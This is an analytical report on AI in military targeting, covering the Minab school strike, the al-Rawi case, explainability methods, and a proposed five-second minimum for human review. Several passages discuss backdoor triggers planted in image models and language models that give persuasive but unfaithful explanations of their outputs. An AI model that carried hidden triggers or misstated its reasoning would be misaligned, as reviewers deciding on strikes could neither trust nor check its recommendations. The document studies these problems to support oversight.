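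In March, Semafor reasoned that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. But in July, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's own target-development platform had carried repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and two of them said this contributed directly to the strike.

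If that is right, the useful explanation was a warning, on the screen before the attack, that the information was years old. Providing it needed no research into how a neural network reasons. The Army had made a similar error with Patriot, when its testers knew that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles but its crews did not. At Minab, by contrast, the warning apparently reached people with the authority to act on it.

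Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law on attacks requires. Having thousands of old entries to recheck before a surprise attack would be a poor excuse for the commanders, because the building had stood in the same place for years and the attackers chose when the war would start. It would be a reasonable excuse if the target were a missile launcher that was about to fire or move. Spending five minutes looking up each of 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, or a day's work for ten or eleven people. They would have had a fair chance of finding a school with a website, though they would not have found every civilian building.

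### Data error and AI error

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI, including Maven, had been used to identify the school as a target. Their question covers several possible faults, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Fault | What goes wrong | How to detect it | Reported at Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | A record is false or out of date | Check the date and origin of the entry | Yes, a school still listed as a naval site |
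| Broken connection | A correct record does not reach the people or software that need it | Search the separate systems | Yes, the 2019 note |
| AI error | Software draws a wrong conclusion from correct records | Correct the records and run it again | Critics suspect it, but nobody has published evidence |
| Approval error | A person overrides a warning or does not check | Read the log of alerts and approvals | Yes, the bypassed alerts |

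The simplest way for investigators to tell the first fault from the third is to change the entry from "naval facility" to "school" and rerun the software. If the site disappears from the list of proposed targets, the software had worked as intended on bad data. If the site stays on the list, the software is faulty.

The published evidence suggests that bad data and human decisions caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. These officials had some interest in protecting a system they were still using, but their account fits the independent evidence about the school's history.

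A company that supplies a language model for secret military work may never see how the customer uses it. Outsiders can therefore probably learn little from Anthropic about whether Claude played any part in the strike, and only the military can establish what the software did.

Armies made such mistakes before they had these tools. Lawfare cites the American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target. It argues that the mere presence of AI in targeting is not the problem at Minab.

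Still, software that makes no error of its own can make a data error more dangerous. Suppose a wrong entry is number 900 on a list. A force that strikes 50 targets a day takes 18 days to reach it, during which an analyst may notice the school or a journalist may write about it, but a force that strikes 1,000 a day reaches it on the first day. If 1 per cent of the entries behind a 13,000-target campaign are badly out of date, about 130 strikes are based on false information, however well the software ranks the targets.

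The same speed could also prevent mistakes. A computer can sort 1,000 targets by the date of their latest satellite picture in less than a second, and can hold back old entries until a named person has looked at a new picture. Summers (2026) makes a similar argument in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. He thinks Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and should redesign it and use the technology to improve it. He also wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements stay human. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, and Summers notes that no fixed rule can answer the second question.

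His proposal is sensible, but according to the Minab reports, the targeting platform already had the alerts and commanders bypassed them. An alert that the most senior user can dismiss without giving a reason will probably fail when that user is in the greatest hurry. Requiring a name and a written reason for each override would slow commanders down slightly and give investigators someone to question.

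### What the inquiry has produced

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that analysts finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, and that their findings indicated American responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage.

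Officials and CNN's sources give different reasons why the third stage did not go ahead. A US official said a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace it, but one of the sources said both could have been done at the same time. The sources also said military leaders were worried about embarrassment. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

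The general sent a report to CENTCOM in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Associated Press (2026) found that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. CENTCOM has let only a few officers see what the service members involved told investigators, although Cohen's sources thought the interviews could help commanders still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes.

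In July, Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Yet Minab should be fairly easy to reconstruct compared with the other cases. A Ukrainian drone destroys its own computer when it hits, and a jammer cannot store most of what it receives. The target list, alerts and approvals for Minab were on computers in American headquarters, and the people who used them are alive and have given interviews. If the military cannot say what happened, either it did not keep ordinary records or it does not want to publish them.

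An official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is probably true, and specialists explained the Patriot shootdowns in a similar way, with responsibility spread so widely that almost nobody answered for anything. But the reports about Minab also describe a specific decision to proceed despite the alerts. Somebody senior made that decision, and an inquiry could name that person before settling how much blame belongs to the analysts, the database managers and the software companies.

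### Whether AI helped to choose a target: Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was a 20-year-old construction student in Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi and killed him.

That month CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death in the strikes. In an investigation published on 10 March 2026, Airwars and The Independent identified the victim as al-Rawi and said he appeared to be the first civilian any military had officially acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

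CENTCOM first told the reporters that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. One expert quoted in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* said the second answer raised "every red flag I can think of".

Both answers can be true if the investigation never looked for signs of AI, though that would reflect poorly on CENTCOM. Airwars has read American assessments of civilian harm, including more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times in 2022, and says none of them examined the technology used to choose the target. If the investigation of al-Rawi's case followed the same practice, the first answer is almost no evidence of whether AI was used.

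Some later accounts make the case sound more certain than it is. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes al-Rawi as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which AI-assisted targeting was officially acknowledged. But Moore acknowledged it for the night's targets as a group, and CENTCOM has not confirmed it for this car. Even so, the evidence favours Airwars. The military knew when and where the strike took place and had written to the victim's family about it, so it should be able to match the strike to a list of about 85 targets easily.

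Establishing whether AI contributed to a strike takes more than a match, because software can be involved to different degrees. It may have found the car in a video before any person noticed it, in which case the strike might never have happened without the software. It may have confirmed a sighting that an analyst had already made. Or it may only have sorted the files, in which case the strike would have happened anyway. An investigator can tell these cases apart only if someone recorded, at the time, who or what first proposed the target and what each later step added.

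Part of such a record may already exist. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure to attach to AI-generated intelligence products. If the disclosure stayed attached to a target from the first image to the strike report, CENTCOM could answer the reporters' question in minutes. The military would also need to keep the software version, the date of the newest picture, any alerts, and the names of the people who approved the target. Marijan asks operators, commanders and legal advisers for this kind of documentation, in a form that an independent reviewer can use. The military could keep these records even if secrecy made them hard to publish.

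Al-Rawi's family has received few answers. A letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025, signed by the Air Force's chief of staff, did not mention how he had died or whether anyone would be held to account. His brother says the US military paid no compensation.

The software may also have been right about the car. Al-Rawi was standing near it, and the mistake may have been that nobody saw him, or that someone saw a figure in the dark and misjudged the blast. His family could not learn which of these happened from a disclosure that AI had identified the car. To find out, investigators would need the last pictures before impact, the estimate of civilian harm, and the name of the person who accepted that estimate.

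## Explanations produced by software: how fast they come and whether they are true

If US Central Command had confirmed that computer vision picked out the parked car Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was standing near, investigators would have wanted to know why the software marked that car. A learned model does not automatically produce an explanation for its output.

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot followed, so the British board could name the criteria the Tornado had met. To make a learned model, engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested image models with roughly 9 million to 88 million of these numbers. Anyone who has the model can print its full calculation for one picture, but it would be a vast list of multiplications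 and additions, with no step that amounts to "this has a gun barrel, so it is a tank".

### How the main methods work

A gradient heat map estimates how much the model's score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

importance of a pixel = size of (change in score / small change in the pixel)

The software calculates this for every pixel at once, by running the model forwards to produce the score and then working backwards through the same layers. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses the coarse picture in one of the last layers, often a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide. A distant lorry 11 pixels long could fit inside one cell, in which case the map would not show which part of the lorry mattered.

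Perturbation methods need no access to the model's internal workings. They alter the input many times and record how the model's score changes. The simplest, occlusion, slides a grey square across the picture. RISE covers the picture with random masks. LIME hides random sets of patches and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, so its explanation strictly describes that weighted sum, which approximates the real model near that one picture. SHAP uses a game theory formula for dividing a payoff among players to average each patch's effect over every combination of the other patches. With 20 patches there are more than a million combinations, so in practice the software samples a few.

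A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the software would have classed a vehicle as a civilian lorry if the vehicle had not had a tube on its roof. Lawyers and investigators can use such a statement directly. Changing "naval facility" to "school" in the Minab target list and rerunning the software would be a counterfactual test of a database entry. Pictures are harder to test this way, because the software may have to search through many edits, and an edited picture may not resemble anything in the training data.

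Example-based methods show the user similar cases that the model learned from. DARPA funded one that explained an algorithm's diagnosis of collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, by showing radiologists other scans with and without the condition. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, a manager of the DARPA programme, the radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than the condition itself. This is useful if they need to know when to overrule the algorithm.

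Engineers can also build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree. The Phalanx gun, which relies mainly on speed and heading, is close to this. Its rules are the explanation, so the software doesn't have to compute one afterwards, and the explanation cannot misstate how the system decided. But armies want software for harder jobs than stopping missiles at sea. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) argues that complicated tasks and changing surroundings push militaries towards opaque models, because simple rules cannot handle a crowded city.

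### What an explanation costs in time

Running time depends mostly on how often a method has to run the model:

time = number of runs × time per run / runs done at once

If one run of the model takes 10 milliseconds, a gradient map takes about 30, because it needs a forward run and a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long. A perturbation method that makes 1,000 runs one after another takes 10 seconds, which is all the time the crew has to decide in the earlier example of a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second.

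The numbers of runs in this table, except the one for exact SHAP, come from *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), which used these settings on images. The last column gives the average times that Nishankar and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, using their own settings.

| Method | Model runs | One after another, at 10 ms a run | Measured time |
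|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 forwards, 1 backwards | About 30 ms | 32 ms |
| Integrated gradients (averages many gradients) | 50 forwards, 50 backwards | About 1.5 s | 0.48 s |
| SHAP, sampled | 25 | 0.25 s | – |
| RISE | 600 | 6 s | 0.67 s |
| LIME | 1,500 | 15 s | 1.5 s |
| SHAP, exact, 20 patches | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours | – |

A graphics processor can handle many altered copies of a picture at once, which is probably why most of the measured times are so much shorter. Occlusion still took 11 seconds per picture. A drone's small computer would presumably be slower at all of these methods.

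Running time hardly matters for target lists. Even at 15 seconds each, LIME explanations for 1,000 targets would occupy one processor for about four hours, and a headquarters could divide the work among several. Running time therefore rules out only the slowest methods in the shortest engagements. This does not show that a crew could use a heat map in those seconds.

### Whether the explanation is true

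A heat map produced in 30 milliseconds may still misrepresent how the model works. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws the usual distinction between a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model reached its output, and a plausible one, which merely sounds reasonable to people. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same dog picture look very similar, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

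Researchers have doubted for years whether such explanations are true. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, recounts the early sanity checks. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some heat-map methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters, so the map could look much the same if they were scrambled. Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the models, and found that several methods did little better than random rankings. In *What Do You See?* (2020), researchers planted hidden triggers in 36 models, so they knew exactly which patch of a picture drove the output. Most of the seven methods they tried failed to find that patch. An enemy who can tamper with training data could plant similar triggers.

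The newer results are not much better. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of artificial birds assembled from six parts, such as wings, beak and tail. They measured each part's true importance to the model by removing it and recording how far the model's score fell. The training pictures also included birds with missing parts, so the model was already familiar with such images. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true importance, no explanation method scored above 0.38.

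The same researchers also turned the birds' outlines into sequences of measurements, which resemble a radar return. RISE scored highest, at 0.52, while a sampled version of SHAP scored 0.007, perhaps partly because the researchers had simplified its settings to save computing time. On tables of three numbers, the plain gradient scored 0.98, but the test favoured this method because it defined importance as the change in score when one number falls by a hundredth of its range, which is nearly the definition of a gradient. None of the nine methods was consistently faithful across all three kinds of data.

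Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight image models. With an older type of network, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside a box around the object in 98 per cent of pictures. With one recent design it did so in 55 per cent, slightly less often than a random point would (about 61 per cent). A miss does not prove that a map is unfaithful, since the model may have relied on the background. But they also ran a standard test of faithfulness, which hides groups of pixels and checks whether the model's score changes as the map predicts. Every method scored close to zero on this test, and the differences between methods were no larger than chance would produce.

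*HiLRP* (2026) reports the same trouble with that test and finds no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformer, the newer type of image model. When a method fails the test, either the maps or the test may be at fault. Either way, a good published score for an explanation method gives a military buyer weak evidence that it works on the model inside a particular weapon, so testers have to check it on that model.

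### Written reasons from language models

Language models produce the most readable explanations because they write in sentences. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise these models to military analysts for briefings and narrative explanations, and that users of Palantir's MetaConstellation can ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the Maven Smart System uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. A model can write a 150-word justification in a few seconds, but a person needs about 45 seconds to read it.

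A reviewer who reads that a building is a target because naval vehicles park there needs to know whether the vehicles affected the recommendation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test for this that changes one detail. In its example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model gives an answer and explains that this seems generous. The tester then inserts the word "secretly". If the answer changes, a faithful explanation must mention the secrecy. With a target file, a tester could change only the date of the newest photograph, then check whether the recommendation and the written reason change together.

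Tests of whether models explain their own answers accurately have had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do on similar inputs. The explanations helped for every model in the study, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

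*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* found that rewording could change what models reported about their own state even when that state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can explain the same input differently from one run to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still calls faithfulness an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

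Correcting a third of wrong predictions would help an engineer compare two versions of a model, but it is a weak basis for approving a strike, because the other two thirds stay wrong and their explanations read just as well. Even an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model can be false about the world, as it would have been at Minab if it had cited the outdated entry "naval facility".

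### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA ran its Explainable AI programme from May 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the aim as creating AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. The intended users were analysts who receive recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of data, and operators who direct autonomous machines. The research teams tried building readable models, training neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers, and fitting simple models to approximate opaque ones.

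DARPA initially assumed that the most accurate models were the hardest to explain, but some of the work suggested that this trade-off was not fixed. One technique checked whether the evidence behind a classification resembled the evidence the model had relied on in training, and corrected the answer if it did not. This raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. Another tool helped people find hidden triggers in tampered models, and as of September 2020 a person using it did better than automated systems.

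The programme also tested explanations on about 12,700 people. Developers of such methods often do no such testing, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*. Turek reports that participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough to need them. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. About 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised, many presumably through online services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the findings are weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave under fire.

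The Pentagon's clearest gain from the programme is a set of testing tools. Kitware, a contractor on the programme, used a one-year follow-on to build the first version of the free, open-source Explainable AI Toolkit. Its heat-map package is meant for data scientists and developers, according to the project's own page (XAITK). In November 2024, Kitware announced a further $2.2 million to develop the toolkit and a companion for Pentagon testing and evaluation (Kitware, 2024). DARPA had set out to help people who use AI in the field, but the programme's best-documented product went to those who test it. Classified systems may contain more of the programme's work, but no public evidence shows a crew or a targeting cell relying on it.

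### The argument that people are opaque too

Liz O'Sullivan, who had left a company over its work on autonomous weapons, objected that nobody could say why such a weapon had killed someone. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a military lawyer, replies that people cannot reliably explain their own decisions either. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but explained the choice by the box or by their mothers' habits. In another, researchers asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces and then sometimes showed them the one they had not picked. People noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and those who missed one readily explained a choice they had not made.

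Her military example is the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. A member of the gunship's crew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground answered that they were hostile because the Taliban held the compound. His answer assumed that they weren't civilians, which was what the crew member was asking.

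Wood accepts that a weapon may be opaque and compares it to a combat dog. Nobody can read the dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it knows better than an animal psychologist when it will behave. He therefore expects explanations to help designers and troubleshooters more than handlers. He also warns that explanations could do harm in the field if commanders came to think that anyone can run a system that explains itself, and so cut the time handlers spend training with it.

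A dog's handler or a gunship's crew can be held to account in ways that don't work on a model. An investigator can question a soldier, compare the answer with what others say, and recommend a punishment, and soldiers know this before they act.

### Before, during and after the engagement

Before a weapon enters service, Kovite's comparison favours the machine, because testers can run a model on the same scene 10,000 times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a soldier. They also have time for slow methods, and can plant known faults to check whether a heat map reveals them. Wood has this use in mind, and the outcome of the DARPA programme supports him. Kwik and Van Engers go further, arguing that using a fully opaque system could break the law, because people who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot meet their legal duties. Wood would reply that thorough testing makes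 behaviour foreseeable without an explanation. But if nobody had tested the model in deep snow, a commander who knew that it recognises lorries by their wheels would at least know that it might miss them there.

Wood is mostly right about engagements that last a few seconds. A drone that has lost its link cannot send anyone an explanation, and a ship's crew has little time to read one. Kovite's case is weaker here than it was in 2019. She thought a machine was unlikely to give a circular answer like the one the gunship's crew received, but language models now write persuasive reasons that may have little to do with how they produced their outputs. Fear of punishment may make people more careful, but it cannot give them more time or information.

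Wood's argument applies less easily to target lists. An officer with half an hour for each name has time to consider the reasons it was listed. The officer needs those reasons most when the software is wrong, which is also when DARPA's participants found explanations most helpful. The useful reasons are mostly the evidence itself, such as an intercepted call or a dated photograph, which the officer can check without trusting the model's explanation of how it used that evidence.

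After an engagement, investigators can rerun the model on the same input and find out which details change its answer. Kovite is right that a soldier's memory offers nothing comparable, but a rerun is possible only if someone kept the input and the software version. Questioning people can establish what training they had, which warnings they received and who gave the order, even if their stated reasons are partly invented. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the Army knew who had ordered the launchers to ready, though it remained unclear why he had overlooked the automatic mode.

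## A proposed five-second minimum for human review, and the experiments behind it

If people have too little time to judge a target, a legislature could require more. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a law that would require at least five seconds for human review before an autonomous lethal engagement. US policy requires human judgment but doesn't define it, so an operator who glances at a recommendation and presses a key may well comply. If the law set a minimum time, anyone with the log could check whether the operator had been given it.

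### The proposal

The five seconds would run from the machine's recommendation to the engagement. ARI wants a human in the loop by default, so it probably means that the weapon would wait for approval, which nobody could give until five seconds had passed. But a five-second window before an "autonomous" engagement could also mean a human on the loop, with the weapon firing after five seconds unless somebody stops it. Congress would have to specify which meaning it intends.

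Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress, much as the government already does for covert action and cyber operations. A waiver would at least identify the officer who decided to skip the review. ARI does not specify whether a waiver would cover a single engagement or a whole campaign.

The law would also exempt defences that cannot work with any delay. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a follow-up by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, cites Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and other systems that shoot down shells and mortar bombs within seconds of detecting them. The minimum would apply by default to lethal decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical.

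The last part of the proposal would require suppliers to show, before winning a contract, that their AI system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. They would also have to deliver a model card, a document that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system was validated, its known failures, and the uses for which it should not be fielded.

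According to ARI, Project Maven's computer vision was trained on images of Afghanistan, and when analysts tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. A model card could have warned the analysts beforehand. ARI names the standards but doesn't set a pass mark for any of them.

### What drivers notice in a few seconds

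ARI justifies the five-second minimum by claiming that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that they gain little after that. These figures come from research on automated cars, whose drivers may suddenly have to take over when they have not been paying attention.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car travelling at about 100 km/h with four or six others around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

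| What participants had to get right | Clip length beyond which they stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| How fast they were going | Still improving at 20 s |

The seven-second figure fits only the results for the number of cars. The three-second figure is harder to find in the results, because participants' knowledge of the lanes had already stopped improving by then. The nearest thing to a minimum comes from a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. They generally found 12 seconds sufficient, and the lowest figure was 3 seconds.

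No clip lasted five seconds. Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general warning time because the time people need depends strongly on how complex the traffic is. They say their results may underestimate the time needed, since participants were alert, had nothing else to do and knew what they would be asked.

Other driving research that Lu and colleagues summarise supports ARI better. In a simulator study by Mok and colleagues, few drivers with two seconds' warning got safely past a hazard, while those with five or eight seconds drove considerably more safely. But *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds, and drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control all along. Checking a target for civilians is more like looking for a pedestrian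 who might step out than like counting cars.

These findings apply only partly to weapons. A radar operator reads a target's speed and heading from the screen, so the machine does the part of the task that took drivers longest. But the operator also has to judge whether an object is what the software says it is, whereas drivers already know what a car is. ARI itself divides awareness into perceiving things, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Lu and colleagues mostly measured the first, but an operator deciding whether to kill someone needs all three.

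### The Canadian shooting experiment

ARI bases its argument against a much longer minimum on a study from a Canadian military laboratory. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 volunteers play a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Volunteers could tell the two apart by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the figure was aiming a rifle. They could also call up a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots.

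The map was up to date in the first and last rounds, but its dots lagged ten seconds behind in the two middle rounds. The volunteers still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies in every round, but they shot significantly more friends when the map lagged, and warning them about the lag made no difference.

ARI treats this as evidence that waiting longer than about ten seconds has drawbacks. The experiment doesn't show that, because the ten seconds were the age of the information, not the time the volunteers had to think. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times, and they call their choice of ten seconds somewhat arbitrary. Their volunteers were laboratory employees and students, and the game contained no civilians.

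An operator who waits five seconds in front of a frozen display fires on information that is five seconds older, and the Canadian volunteers could not correct for old information even when they knew it was old. A law that requires a delay should therefore also require the display to keep updating. The same finding suggests that a warning about outdated data may do little good unless someone is also required to fetch newer data.

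### Whether ten seconds is already too short

ARI writes in the proposal that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless, because the operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it in time. If that is right, an operator with five seconds has no real control either, which undermines the case for a five-second minimum.

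Viteznik accepts that five seconds might not have prevented the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado in 2003, but argues that a minimum "can make a fix possible". On this view, people need at least roughly five seconds to exercise judgement, and preventing such errors also depends on training, displays and command culture.

The two figures also cover different periods, but that may not be enough to reconcile them. ARI's ten seconds run from detection to impact, and the machinery uses some of them, while the five are for review alone. A crew with ten seconds in total might therefore have only three for review, and requiring five would make their shot too late.

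The Tornado is an awkward example because the Patriot crew probably had about a minute and thought they were shooting at an incoming missile, a kind of target ARI would exempt. If the exemption depends on the type of target, the software's classification determines whether the law applies, and an aircraft it mistakes for a missile loses the law's protection. Congress could avoid this by listing exempt systems instead, but Patriot shoots at both aircraft and missiles, so Congress would have to either exempt it for both or require the delay for both.

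### How people check a machine's advice

Extra seconds help only if operators use them to question the machine's output. ARI cites a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings for the claim that automation bias worsens as operators have less time. Cummings advised against high levels of automation in command and control because the situations are risky and complex and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. This advice supports leaving more of the work to people, but it does not support any particular number of seconds.

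*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment here, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

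Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make some operators trust it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

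| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (paper's tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice (paper's text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the source was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper gives two different overall rates, but in both the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. The cadets also paid attention to whether the source had been tested, which the public hardly did. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could have worked out the answer from the picture, the public followed wrong advice 9 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest their training may be why, though they say they cannot prove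 it.

Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In practice rounds the public did barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stand by their first answer, while the cadets could more often see that the advice was wrong. The two surveys were also three years apart. Ordinary soldiers may do worse than the cadets, whose training Horowitz described to Defense One as "probably not representative of the average military right now".

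Neither experiment shows what difference an extra second makes. No participant had a five-second limit, and the rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden.

The participants also received no reasons for the advice. A sentence about how thoroughly someone had tested the source helped the cadets, and an operator could learn that information in training, long before an alarm. Reading the reasons for a particular recommendation takes longer. At about 200 words a minute, an operator can read 17 words in five seconds, and can't watch the target while reading.

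Kahn and colleagues add that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI, which fits the results of DARPA's programme. According to research they cite, the most effective designs get users to check the machine's answer independently. For example, a display could ask operators to make their own identification before it shows them the software's. These experiments did this, but they gave participants at least seven seconds for that step alone.

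### The Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, to find out how much software could speed up battle management. Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) quotes the officer who led the first experiment as saying that machine support can dramatically reduce decision time and improve decisions. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* makes similar claims for the third, held in September.

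The second trial, held that summer, is the most useful for judging a minimum review time. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software that picks the best available weapon for a given target. Crews using the software then competed against crews working without it.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable. One kind of error was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

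The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable. It reports accuracy comparable to people's and 30 times as many options, although Claude's figures of ten and three give only about three times as many. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. Neither account gives the number of operators or explains how the judges decided whether a plan was valid.

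Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, 90 of those would be invalid. A person who spent five seconds on each of the 300 would need 25 minutes, longer than the unaided crew took to think of three plans. With ten plans, the software has a real advantage, because a reviewer could spend about 95 seconds on each and still finish within 16 minutes.

Five seconds is therefore a very small part of the time such software saves. A reviewer with 95 seconds could look up the weather over the target and notice that an infrared weapon won't work. A reviewer with five seconds could do so only if the weather was already on the same screen. If Congress wants a minimum for planned strikes, these figures support one of a minute or more.

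### What a delay costs against a faster enemy

Some of the cost is easy to calculate, because a target moves while the operator waits:

distance covered = speed × 5 seconds

| Target | Speed | Distance covered in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.4 m/s | 7 m |
| Lorry | 40 km/h | 56 m |
| Fast attack boat | 50 knots | 129 m |
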